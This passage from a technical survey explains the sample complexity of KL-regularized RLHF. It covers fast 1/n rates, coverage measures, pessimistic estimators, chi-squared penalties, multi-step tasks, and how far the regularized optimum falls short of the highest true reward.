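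For example, suppose two answers are equally good, the reference gives each 50%, and β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates the first answer by 0.1, the policy gives it 73% and the shortfall is 0.011. Halving the error to 0.05 lowers the policy's probability for that answer to 62% and cuts the shortfall to 0.003, about a quarter of its previous value.

Theorists analyzed this objective for some time without finding the fast rate. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the older argument, which starts from the fact that the shortfall equals the average of Δ over q's answers, minus its average over p's answers, plus a third term that is never positive. The older proofs dropped the third term and bounded each average separately by the size of the error, which gives a rate of 1/√n. The rate is slow because bounding the averages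 separately ignores that q and p are nearly the same policy, so their averages nearly cancel. Dropping the third term matters little, because the difference between the two averages is about Var(Δ)/β, only twice the true shortfall.

### When the fast rate begins

Suppose the error has variance 1/n. This is roughly true when there are many answers and each one's reward is the average of n ratings with noise variance 1. At β = 0.1, the quadratic formula gives a loss of 5/n. The table compares this with a slow rate of exactly 1/√n.

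| Ratings (n) | Slow rate, 1/√n | Fast rate, 1/(2βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

The first two rows are rough because the derivation assumed errors much smaller than β, and at n = 100 the typical error equals β. When errors are larger than β, the policy follows the highest estimate almost as closely as it would without a penalty, and the slow rate applies. The rate changes when 1/√n is about β, which happens at n of order 1/β². That is about 100 ratings per answer for β = 0.1 and about a million for β = 0.001. A real reward model shares information between answers, so these counts do not translate directly into the size of a preference dataset.

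No method can do better than this in general. Suppose the first of two answers is either better than the second by D or worse by D, and the ratings can't show which. With a 50–50 reference, the safest policy stays at 50–50, and its shortfall in either case is β log cosh(D/(2β)). This is about D²/(8β) when D is much smaller than β, and about D/2 when D is much larger. Since n ratings can't reliably reveal a gap much below 1/√n, a loss of order 1/(βn) or 1/√n, whichever is smaller, is unavoidable. Liu (2026) uses this expression for the shortfall in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* to prove a single lower bound that covers both regimes.

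Solving for n gives the number of samples needed for a shortfall of at most ε. Up to constants, it is

1/(ε × max(ε, β)).

With β = 0.1, reaching a shortfall of ε = 0.01 takes about 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, and reaching 0.001 takes about 10,000 instead of a million. The penalty cuts the number of samples by a factor of β/ε, so the reduction grows as developers demand more accuracy. If ε is larger than β, there is no reduction.

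### The loss includes the penalty

All the fast rates in this section are for loss on the regularized objective, which measures how far a policy falls short of p rather than of the highest possible reward. In the chewing-gum example at β = 1, more ratings quickly bring the policy close to one that repeats the myth 40% of the time. In the example with two equally good answers, the policy lost no reward by favoring one of them, and the whole shortfall of 0.011 was the penalty for moving away from the reference.

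A very strong penalty makes the target easy to reach. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference model is at most 1/(8β) below the optimum of the regularized objective before any ratings are collected. At β = 10, that gap is at most 0.0125. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that a method with very small loss on the regularized objective may still be far from the best on ordinary reward. They add that analyses that measure ordinary reward still find a sample count of order 1/ε², even for algorithms that use the penalty.

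### Other conditions that give fast rates

Fast rates are much older than KL-penalized training. In a 1974 book, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that a learner choosing among classifiers reaches the 1/n rate if one of the candidates makes no errors, but in general only 1/√n. Theorists have since found many weaker conditions for fast rates, and *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) showed that most of them are special cases of a single condition.

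The simplest condition is a gap between the best answer and the rest. If the gap is at least g, the learner picks the best answer once all errors in its estimates are below g/2. Tsybakov's margin condition is a softer version for classification. It allows cases where both labels are almost equally likely, but requires them to be rare.

The Bernstein condition extends this idea to other losses. A candidate's excess loss is its loss minus the loss of the best candidate on the same example. The condition requires the variance of the excess loss to be at most B mᵇ, where m is its mean, B is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1. After n examples, the noise in the average excess loss is about √(B mᵇ/n). A candidate can beat the best one by luck only if this noise is at least as large as m, which requires m to be below about (B/n)^(1/(2−b)). This bound gives the slow rate when b = 0, the fast rate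 when b = 1, and n^(−2/3) when b = 1/2. Near ties between very different answers violate the condition for every b above zero, because the mean difference between their ratings can be arbitrarily small while the variance stays the same.

The condition that van Erven and colleagues put at the center of their account, and call the central condition, requires some constant c > 0 such that, for every candidate f,

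E[exp(c × (loss of the best candidate − loss of f))] ≤ 1.

Multiplying this over independent examples shows that f beats the best candidate by a total of at least t with probability at most e^(−ct), however many examples there are. An inferior candidate is therefore unlikely to build a large lead by luck. For bounded losses, the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with b = 1, and weaker versions match smaller values of b.

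Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, derived an explicit bound from the same condition. If there are N candidates and losses lie between 0 and V, then with probability 1 − δ the candidate that best fits n examples has an excess loss of at most 6 max(V, 1/c)(log(1/δ) + log N)/n. With 1,000 candidates, V = c = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.006. They also studied problems where the condition fails. In a certain sense, such a problem has several best candidates that lie far apart, and there are problems very close to it that are slow to learn. One example is choosing between two tied answers.

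Strong convexity asks for a loss that rises at least quadratically as the learner moves away from the optimum. A KL penalty creates this property. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on KL divergence,

β KL(π, p) ≥ (β/2) × (Σ |π(y) − p(y)|)².

A policy that is nearly optimal on the regularized objective must therefore have nearly the same probabilities as the optimum, p. A policy with shortfall m differs from p by at most √(2m/β) in total probability, so errors in the reward change the comparison between the two policies by at most √(2m/β) times the largest error. The square of this bound is proportional to m/β, so the Bernstein argument applies with b = 1 and again gives the rate 1/(βn).

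Developers usually can't check in advance whether a task has a gap, a margin or an error-free candidate. But they can choose β, and any β above zero gives a single optimum with curvature around it. The penalty does this by changing the objective, and the new optimum moves toward the reference as β grows.

Curvature can matter even when the learner already knows the rewards quite well. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) studied multi-step tasks in which the learner has a fixed dataset and a short list of candidate value functions, which give the expected future reward of each action. They built tasks with only four candidates, one of them correct, in which the learner still couldn't tell which action was safe without a very large number of samples. Any one of three conditions solves this problem, namely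 a gap between the best and second-best actions, regularization, or what they call a curved decision boundary. Their sample count with regularization is of order 1/ε², down from 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. The penalty therefore makes learning possible in this harder setting, but it has not yet been proven to give a fast rate.

### Theorems for single answers

Zhao, Ye and colleagues' 2024 paper was the first to prove the 1/ε rate for the problem that language-model developers usually face. A prompt arrives, the policy gives one answer, and someone rates it. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. Their upper bound assumes that

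- the true reward function belongs to a known class,
- ratings lie between 0 and a limit B,
- the developers can compute the regularized optimum for any reward function in the class,
- the reference policy covers the possible answers well enough.

Let N be the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. For fixed B, the number of ratings needed for a shortfall of order ε is then of order

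log N/(βε),

plus a number that depends on coverage and β but hardly on ε. Only the logarithm of N matters, so squaring the number of candidate reward functions merely doubles the number of ratings.

They also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, some problems require at least order log N/(βε) or log N/ε² ratings, whichever is smaller. These problems have many prompts with two answers each, one of which succeeds with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + c. Finding the better answer to one prompt takes about 1/c² ratings, and not knowing it lowers the objective by about c²/β as long as c is below β. Setting c to about √(βε) makes that loss about ε and the number of ratings per prompt about 1/(βε).

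The same rates hold for comparisons between answers, with an extra factor of e^B in the upper bound. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model's S-shaped curve. If two answers differ in reward by 5, people prefer the better one 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 6, 99.8%. Telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. The factor is 2.7 for B = 1 but about 22,000 for B = 10, so the guarantee is weak when rewards are large. In a small simulation with five possible answers, Zhao and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty markedly affected the number of samples needed, as the theory predicts.

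More recent work has filled in the weak-penalty regime. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, considered S prompts and A answers, with n ratings collected in advance from the reference policy. Their algorithm lowers the estimated reward of answers with few ratings, so that lucky scores do not mislead it. With C as a measure of coverage, its shortfall is, up to logarithmic factors,

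SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) otherwise.

Lower bounds of the same form have been proved for both cases. If SAC is 1,000 and n is a million, the dividing line is at β = 0.032. The shortfall is of order 0.01 at β = 0.1, and of order 0.03 with a very weak penalty. The lower bound for weak penalties uses problems where several answers tie for best, because such ties slow learning when there is no penalty.

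The fast rate holds for either direction of the KL divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, proved a sample count of order 1/ε for a penalty with the two policies swapped in the divergence. Here too, the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

### Learning while answering

Developers can also collect ratings while the policy is changing. Theorists then measure regret, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over T rounds. If the shortfall in round t is about 1/√t, the regret is about 2√T. If it is about 1/(2βt), the regret is about log(T)/(2β). At β = 0.1, the first regret is about 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, while the second is about 46 and 69.

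*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for contextual bandits with regret that grows only logarithmically. Each round works as follows.

1. Fit a reward function to all ratings so far.
2. Add a bonus to each answer, which is larger where the data leave more doubt about the reward.
3. Compute the regularized optimum for the reward plus bonus, and draw the next answer from it.

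The algorithm's regret is of order (d/β) log(NT), where d measures how often the rewards of new prompts and answers can be hard to predict from earlier ones. The bonus steers the policy toward answers with uncertain rewards, so the reference doesn't need to cover every answer in advance. With high probability, the bonus also keeps the algorithm from underestimating any reward. The proof can therefore bound the shortfall by the squared error on the answers the policy gives, which are the ones people rate. The theorem assumes direct ratings between 0 and 1, and a true reward function within the learner's class.

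Zhao and colleagues note that very large language models have improved a great deal after training on only tens of thousands of samples, and they take this as a sign that KL-regularized training is efficient. The evidence is weak because those models also started from strong bases. Only a comparison of similar runs with and without the penalty could separate its effect from that of the base model.

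For a single prompt with K possible answers, Ji, Zhao and colleagues determined the regret almost exactly. If β is above √(K/T), the regret lies between order (K/β) log T and order (K/β) log² T, ignoring other logarithmic factors. If β is below √(K/T), it is of order √(KT), as in a problem without a penalty. With 10 answers and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01. The threshold falls as T grows, so any fixed β eventually gives logarithmic regret, but with a small β this can take a very large number of rounds.

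### Tasks with several steps

In a multi-step task, each action leads to a new situation, called a state, with further choices. The penalty applies at every step. A policy's shortfall is then β times the KL divergence from the optimum's choices, summed over the steps it takes. Errors accumulate, so the number of steps H affects how many samples the learner needs.

Researchers found the fast rate here before they found it for single answers. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that receives no reward and tries to make its path through an environment as unpredictable as possible. Maximizing the entropy of its choices is the same as penalizing KL divergence from a reference that picks every action with equal probability. They proved that the agent can learn this in on the order of 1/ε trials, and extended the result to tasks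 with rewards and an entropy bonus. They described regularization as accepting some bias in order to need fewer samples.

Their result mattered mainly in principle. For S states, A actions and H steps, the fast algorithm needs about H⁸S⁴A/ε trials, and a simpler one needs about H³SA/ε² when ε is small. With 10 steps and 10 states, the fast algorithm needs fewer trials only if ε is below about 10⁻⁸. The same group's *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) reduced the count to about H⁵S²A/(βε) for tasks with a KL penalty.

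The dependence on H is worse when the learner must use old data. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyzed Q-learning, which updates its estimate of each action's future reward one observation at a time. Their basic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε samples, multiplied by a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10¹³ with five steps and β = 1. A version that lowers its estimates for rarely seen actions replaces the exponential factor with H⁷.

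In November 2026, Liu found the right dependence for learners with a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action they ask about. The tasks have no fixed length, but later rewards count for less, and H is the effective number of steps that matter. If there are K pairs of a state and an action, the number of simulated steps needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

KH³/(ε × max(ε, β)),

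plus a smaller term of order KH. This is the one-step formula multiplied by KH³. The method is simple: sample every pair equally often, estimate the transition probabilities from the counts, and compute the regularized optimum for the estimated task. A matching lower bound holds even for algorithms that choose each query in light of the previous ones, provided ε is below about H and H²/β. The fast rate begins when each pair has about H³/β² samples.

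Earlier upper bounds for this setting had a factor of H⁵ in the fast regime. A direct argument gives H⁴, because the squared error of the estimated values can be as large as H³/N, where N is the number of samples per pair, and this error is summed over about H steps. But the value error at one step includes the errors of later steps, so adding these errors up counts some of them repeatedly. Liu tracked how the errors combine along a whole path and showed that their total contribution is only of order H³/N. Tasks without a penalty also require H³, so the penalty speeds up learning without making it more sensitive to the length of the task.

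The remaining H³ arises because a path can visit the same uncertain state about H times, and one wrong estimate affects the path at each visit. When no uncertain state can occur twice on a path, the loss after many samples grows only as H².

Liu also ran simulations on a small task with one decision between two actions. Each action leads to a state that gives a reward at every step until the agent drops out, and the two states have slightly different dropout rates. With H = 40 and four values of β, the worst loss fell like 1/√N at first and like 1/N after N passed about H³/β². The loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve for sample sizes from 100 to 30 million. In the 1/N regime, it grew like H^3.02 as H rose from 20 to 320. In a version of the task without repeated visits, the predicted loss grew like H^2.06.

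When there are many samples, the theory also predicts the size of the loss on a particular task. The formula is the multi-step version of Var(Δ)/(2β), where Var(Δ) is a weighted variance of the value errors. On seven test tasks, it agreed with the measured loss to within 2.1%. On randomly generated tasks, the loss was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, so the H³ formula can greatly overstate the number of samples an ordinary task needs.

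The theorem assumes known rewards and unknown transitions, whereas in language-model training the transitions are known exactly, because each token is added to the text, and the reward has to be learned. The number of possible texts would also make K astronomically large. The theorem is closer to describing an agent that acts in an unfamiliar environment, though such an agent usually has no simulator and must reach a state before it can learn about it. Tiapkin and colleagues have conjectured a similar rate for learning without a simulator, but nobody has proved it.

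## How much depends on what the base already says?

Fast rates assume that people rate answers relevant to the final policy. In most training pipelines, the base model is the reference and also writes the answers that people rate. If the base gives an answer once in 1,000 tries, that answer appears about 10 times among 10,000 rated answers to the same prompt. With a noise variance of 1 per rating, its average rating is typically off by 0.32, compared with 0.014 for an answer the base gives half the time. So the reward estimate is least certain for answers the base rarely gives, and these may be the ones that training should make common.

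*Coverage*, or *concentrability*, is how well the reference's answers represent those of another policy, usually the regularized optimum p. Theorists measure it in two main ways, and in both a smaller number means better coverage.

### Ratios and features

The simplest measure is the largest ratio between the optimum's probability and the reference's,

C = max p(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

This ratio equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z by the closed form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so C is at most exp(1/β). This bound is 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore guarantees good coverage, because it keeps the optimum near the reference.

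The ratio treats every answer as unrelated to the others, but a reward model generalizes, so ratings of one answer also carry information about similar ones. Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a measure, D², that accounts for this. For two candidate reward functions, their squared disagreement about one answer is divided by their average squared disagreement over the reference's answers. D² is the largest value this fraction can take for any pair of candidates and any answer. If D² is 50 and two candidates have an average squared disagreement of 0.0002 on the reference's answers, they differ by at most 0.1 on any answer.

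With one prompt and no similarity between answers, D² is 1 divided by the base's probability of giving its rarest answer. If the base gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, D² is 1,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, a well-chosen reference can bring D² down to about d, however many answers exist. Zhao and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on forward KL that the reward of a rare answer is easy to estimate if every candidate reward function gives it nearly the same reward as some common answer.

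### A second round of ratings

Poor coverage costs much less if developers can collect ratings twice. Zhao and colleagues analyzed this procedure:

1. Draw answers from the reference, have people rate them, and fit a reward function.
2. Compute the regularized optimum for that function. This is the intermediate policy.
3. Draw new answers from the intermediate policy and have people rate those.
4. Fit a second reward function to both batches, and output its regularized optimum.

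For a fixed range of rewards, and leaving out the factor log N for the number of candidate reward functions, the procedure needs about

D²/β² + 1/(βε)

ratings for a shortfall of ε on the regularized objective. The first term is the size of the first batch, and the second term is the size of the second.

Coverage adds to the number of ratings needed instead of multiplying it, because the first batch only has to make the reward roughly right. After D²/β² ratings, the average squared error on the reference's answers is about β²/D². By the definition of D², the error on any single answer is then at most about β. Errors of this size change the probabilities in the closed form by at most a constant factor, which the proof bounds by e⁴, or about 55. The intermediate policy therefore gives each answer at least 1/55 of its probability under the optimum, however poor the reference's coverage was.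 The second batch comes from this policy, so the fast rate applies to it without a factor of D².

Suppose β = 0.1 and D² = 1,000. For a shortfall of ε = 0.001, the first batch needs about 100,000 ratings and the second about 10,000. If all answers come from the reference, the bound is D²/(βε), or 10 million ratings. For a shortfall of 0.1, both approaches need about 100,000 ratings, so using two batches saves nothing.

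The policy changes only once during data collection, which suits human labeling because collecting ratings while a model is being updated is expensive. The number of additional samples needed depends on the feature-based measure. For a version of the ratio C that covers all policies near the reference, Zhao and colleagues proved only a bound of C/(βε) samples, where C is a multiplier, and left open whether C could be an added term instead.

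### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Developers often have only one batch of ratings. Among many rare answers, a few will score too high by chance, and a policy trained on the raw averages will favor those answers. *Pessimism* counters this by subtracting an uncertainty margin from each estimated reward.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, introduced a pessimistic algorithm called KL-PCB. Ji and colleagues adapted it to S prompts with A possible answers each. For an answer with m ratings, it averages them and subtracts

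√(4 log(2SA/δ)/m),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. An answer without ratings gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1. The algorithm then puts the lowered rewards into the usual closed form.

With one prompt, 1,000 possible answers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.09 for an answer with 5,000 ratings and 2.1 for an answer with 10. Rewards only range from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 2.1, even a perfect average over 10 ratings cannot make that answer attractive.

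Pessimism helps by making the error one-sided. Let ζ(y) be the true reward of y minus its lowered reward. With high probability, ζ(y) is nonnegative for every y.

1. The learned policy q is proportional to p(y) exp(−ζ(y)/β). Its shortfall, β KL(q, p), therefore equals −E_q[ζ] − β log E_p[exp(−ζ/β)].
2. By Jensen's inequality, the second term is at most E_p[ζ], so the shortfall is at most E_p[ζ] − E_q[ζ].
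3. The factor exp(−ζ/β) averages at most 1 under p, so normalizing can only raise the weights. Hence E_q[ζ] is at least E_p[ζ exp(−ζ/β)].
4. The shortfall is therefore at most E_p[ζ(1 − exp(−ζ/β))], which is no larger than E_p[ζ²]/β and no larger than E_p[ζ].

Both final averages weight answers by how often the optimal policy gives them, so the reward of an answer it rarely gives can be very uncertain without doing much harm. Without pessimism, errors on the learned policy's answers also matter, and that policy favors answers whose estimated rewards are too high.

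Step 4 also explains the fast and slow rates given earlier for this algorithm. Since ζ² is roughly 1 divided by the number of ratings, E_p[ζ²] is at most about SAC/n. Dividing this by β gives the fast rate, and taking its square root gives the slow one. Both are optimal up to logarithmic factors, so the number of ratings needed is of order

SAC/(ε × max(ε, β)).

Here coverage multiplies the amount of data needed, which is unavoidable when the dataset is fixed. Zhao and colleagues had proved in 2025 that coverage of the optimum is sufficient and necessary for the fast rate, but their lower bound lacked the factor A. Ji and colleagues recovered this factor under a strong penalty by building problems in which a large share of the answers have uncertain rewards. The optimum keeps probability on all of these answers, so every misjudged reward adds to the loss. In their tied problems for weak penalties,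 the optimum spreads over the best third of the answers. This keeps C at 3 when the reference is uniform, but the learner still has many bad answers to rule out.

A method that uses plain estimates instead of pessimistic ones can also get a rate of 1/n. However, the bound that Ji and colleagues cite for such a method has a factor of exp(1/β) where their own bound has the actual coverage. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, even if the base already gives the best answers often.

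### When outcomes are random

When a language model picks a token, the next state is certain. In a deterministic task like this, with H steps and at most 1 unit of reward per step, the optimal policy gives any complete path at most exp(H/β) times its reference probability. This cap does not apply in an unpredictable environment, because after each unlucky outcome the optimal policy can again favor actions that lead toward a valuable state, and each such choice further multiplies the path's probability relative to the reference.

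Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proved in November that a weaker form of coverage survives. If an event has probability P on the optimum's paths, it has probability at least

exp(−2.75H/β) × P^(1 + 6H/β)

on the reference's paths, where H is now the effective number of steps. At β = 6H, an event with a 1% chance under the optimum has at least a 0.006% chance under the reference. At β = H, the guaranteed chance is only about 6 in 10¹⁶. Coverage really can fall off as a power of P, as Liu showed with a chain of states that the agent must pass one after another.

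For data from a fixed sampling plan, with K pairs of a state and an action, every method needs at least on the order of

KCH³/(ε × max(ε, β))

samples on some tasks when ε is small. This is the formula for learning with a simulator, multiplied by coverage. A pessimistic algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors when β is at least 1.4H. Such a penalty is very strong, since it holds the optimum's probability for each action to about twice the reference's or less. For weaker penalties, Liu proved a bound with H⁴, or with H³ once every relevant pair has enough samples. The constants are large: at the sample sizes that Liu simulated, the bounds exceed the loss from simply keeping the reference.

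If the reference collects the data, the same algorithm needs no separate coverage assumption. For β of at least 1.4H, the number of samples needed to reach accuracy ε grows as (1/ε)^(1 + 6H/β), which is 1/ε² at β = 6H. Some increase over 1/ε is unavoidable, but the increase required by Liu's lower bound is large only when ε is extremely small.

The most practical finding concerns the *plug-in estimator*, which computes the regularized optimum from estimates taken at face value. This simple method is optimal with a simulator, but Liu built a single-decision task in which it fails on data from the reference. Half the time, the reference takes a main action, which leads to a permanently rewarding state with 75% probability. The other half, it takes one of about n/H rare actions, each with a 50% chance of success. The data contain about one trial of each rare action. Many of these trials succeed,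 and the actions that succeeded then have an estimated success rate of 100%.

The plug-in policy puts at least half its probability on these lucky actions, and on average it loses at least 9% of the highest possible reward, even though coverage is good (the ratios p/π₀ sum to at most 6 over the pairs that matter). The pessimistic algorithm avoids the error because a single trial leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. The failure requires a weak penalty, with β below roughly H/log n. Nobody knows whether pessimism is needed when the penalty is strong. In a simulation of another task at β = 8H, the plug-in estimator lost less than the pessimistic ones.

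### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that a KL penalty does not by itself prevent overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. A reward model may have a small average squared error on the reference's answers, but on another policy's answers that error can be larger by a factor of up to the largest ratio π/π₀. How large the average absolute error can be depends on the mean of this ratio over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the mean of the ratio's logarithm, so the penalty grows much more slowly than the possible error. If a policy always gives one answer that the reference gives once in 1,000 times, the mean ratio is 1,000 but the KL divergence is only 6.9.

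They illustrate this with an example that has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, and a useless answer otherwise. The safe answer has reward 0.5, one rare answer has reward 1, and the other two answers have reward 0. The learner knows all this except which rare answer is the good one. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in n comparisons, in which case the learner has to guess which one is good.

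The table shows the result of a wrong guess for n = 1,000, calculated from the closed forms. The chi-squared columns use the alternative penalty that Huang and colleagues propose. The reference earns 0.25.

| β | KL: share of bad rare answer | KL: true reward | Chi-squared: share of bad rare answer | Chi-squared: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
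| 0.15 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |

At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy is far worse than the model it started from. It gives the safe answer, the only good one in the data, just 4% of the time, which is less often than the starting model does. Huang and colleagues connect this drop to reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

The KL penalty works well in this example with β = 0.15, so the example alone doesn't show that the penalty is flawed. Huang and colleagues therefore built a more elaborate problem in which every β fails, through either overoptimization or bias. On that problem, even with the best β for each method, DPO's loss falls exponentially more slowly than their alternative's.

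Their alternative penalizes the mean of the ratio itself, which is the chi-squared divergence up to constants. They change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of π/π₀ with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clip extreme values. They keep the logarithm because DPO's derivation works only if the optimum gives every answer some probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, the new optimum raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05 this limit is 21, compared with 485 million under KL.

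The resulting guarantee applies to the true reward, without the penalty. If β suits C₁ and the range of rewards is fixed, the new method falls short of any policy whose mean ratio to the reference is C₁ by at most order √(C₁/n). The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. In the example, C₁ is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 2,000 for always giving the good rare one, so only the first is a realistic target.

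KL-PCB, from the later work on pessimism, keeps the KL penalty and still needs coverage only of the optimum. If the learner in the example had 2,000 individual ratings, KL-PCB would estimate the reward at −1 for the unseen answers and about 0.36 for the safe answer. At β = 0.05, it would then choose the safe answer almost every time. The weakness therefore comes from combining a weak KL penalty with reward estimates that aren't adjusted for uncertainty, not from the KL penalty alone. The plug-in estimator in Liu's example fails for the same reason.

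The chi-squared penalty is still useful because it needs no explicit margin. Counting ratings per answer doesn't work for a language model, because long answers almost never repeat. The general version of KL-PCB instead bases its margins on D², which developers can only approximate for a neural network. The two guarantees also differ, because the one for KL-PCB concerns the regularized objective.

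### Penalties that need no coverage

On the regularized objective, a chi-squared penalty removes the coverage condition. The KL and chi-squared divergences are both *f-divergences*, which average a convex function f of the ratio z = π/π₀ over answers drawn from the reference π₀. For chi-squared, f is a parabola, which has constant curvature, while for KL, f(z) = z log z, whose curvature 1/z decreases as the ratio grows.

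If the curvature of f is at least α everywhere, an error Δ in the reward causes a shortfall of at most E[Δ²]/(2αβ), where the average is over the reference's answers. People rated these same answers, so the bound has no coverage factor. Zhao and colleagues proved that about log N/(αβε) ratings suffice in this case, without pessimism, and that this is the best possible rate.

The shortfall is again measured from a regularized optimum, which a stronger penalty keeps closer to the base. If the best answer has a base probability of 0.1%, the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.05 gives it a probability of roughly 2% at most. Learning takes less data partly because the model no longer has to learn to give answers often when they are rare under the base.

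This result doesn't cover forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, because its curvature also fades at large ratios. For a table of prompts and answers, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2026 that a pessimistic algorithm needs at most about C²SA/(βε) ratings. Their lower bound, SA/(βε), lacks the C² factor, so it is still unknown how many extra ratings poor coverage requires under forward KL.

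### Searching for rare answers

Ratings usually cost more than generated text, so a learner could draw many answers and have people rate only a few. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) counted ratings and generated answers separately. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of d features, which corresponds to tuning only the last layer of a network.

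Standard online training samples answers from the current policy and rates every one. A rare good answer is rated only when it happens to be sampled, so the number of ratings needed can grow like the smaller of C and exp(1/β). Methods designed to find informative answers can avoid this growth. One earlier algorithm needs only about d²/ε² ratings regardless of the base's coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

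Foster and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary for efficient computation. In their hardest problems, the reward depends on finding one hidden answer. An algorithm must either search a space of parameters that grows exponentially with d or draw about C answers from the base to find it. The lower bound on draws applies to any algorithm that reaches answers by sampling from such models, unless it collects ratings for a large share of all possible answers.

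Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of ratings low and pays for poor coverage in computation.

1. Draw many pairs of answers from the base. Request ratings for a pair only if its features differ in a direction that earlier ratings have not yet pinned down.
2. Fit a reward function, and ignore its predictions wherever the first step left too much doubt.
3. Draw answers from the base and accept each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. The accepted answers follow the new policy. Collect ratings for some of them, refit, and repeat.

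The first step can involve any number of draws, but the number of ratings stays bounded because d features give only a limited number of directions to estimate. For ε below β, the algorithm needs about d²/(βε) ratings in total, so the fast rate holds with no factor for coverage. But the number of draws grows in proportion to C. If the optimum gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the base, the algorithm needs on the order of 1,000 draws for each answer it produces, even after learning has finished.

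Building the search into the training loss would avoid that last drawback. But Foster and colleagues showed that, under a standard conjecture about hard search problems, no method that explores only with trained policies of this type can in general keep both the number of ratings and the computing time manageable.

Exploring within an answer can greatly reduce the computation the search needs. If the optimum gives each token at most twice its base probability, the ratio for a whole answer of 100 tokens can reach 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. A second algorithm tries continuations from partial answers, and the computation it needs depends on the ratio per token, which is 2 here. It requires the optimum to be a token-by-token model with the same kind of features, and a simple reward does not guarantee this. It otherwise needs far more resources than SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues describe it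 as a proof of concept.

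## Does the faster learning carry over to the true reward?

The faster learning generally does not carry over to the true reward. The fast rates describe how quickly a learned policy approaches the regularized optimum, which earns less than the highest possible true reward. Lowering β reduces this deficit but also slows learning. If developers choose β to keep the sum of the deficit and the remaining learning error small, the guarantee on the true reward improves only like 1/√n, the same slow rate as without a penalty. The faster learning does carry over in some cases, for instance when the best answers are clearly better than the rest, or when the reference is already close to an excellent policy.

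### What the regularized optimum gives up

Let R(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and R* the highest value that any policy can reach. With p as the regularized optimum and q as the learned policy, the loss of true reward splits into two parts:

R* − R(q) = [R* − R(p)] + [R(p) − R(q)].

The first bracket is the inherited bias, and the second is the reward lost by finding q instead of p.

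*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a short proof of a well-known bound on the bias.

1. A best policy π* has a regularized objective of J(π*) = R* − β KL(π*, π₀).
2. The regularized optimum maximizes J, so J(p) is at least J(π*).
3. The penalty is never negative, so R(p) is at least J(p).

Together these steps give R* − R(p) ≤ β KL(π*, π₀).

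If several answers tie for best, the bound holds for every policy that gives only those answers, so we can use the policy closest to the base. That policy drops all other answers and keeps the base's relative odds among the best ones. If the base gives the best answers a total probability of ρ, this policy multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/ρ. Its KL divergence from the base is then log(1/ρ), so the bias is at most β log(1/ρ).

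Applying step 3 to the learned policy gives a bound on the whole loss:

R* − R(q) ≤ β log(1/ρ) + [J(p) − J(q)].

The last bracket is the shortfall on the regularized objective, which is the quantity that falls at the fast rate.

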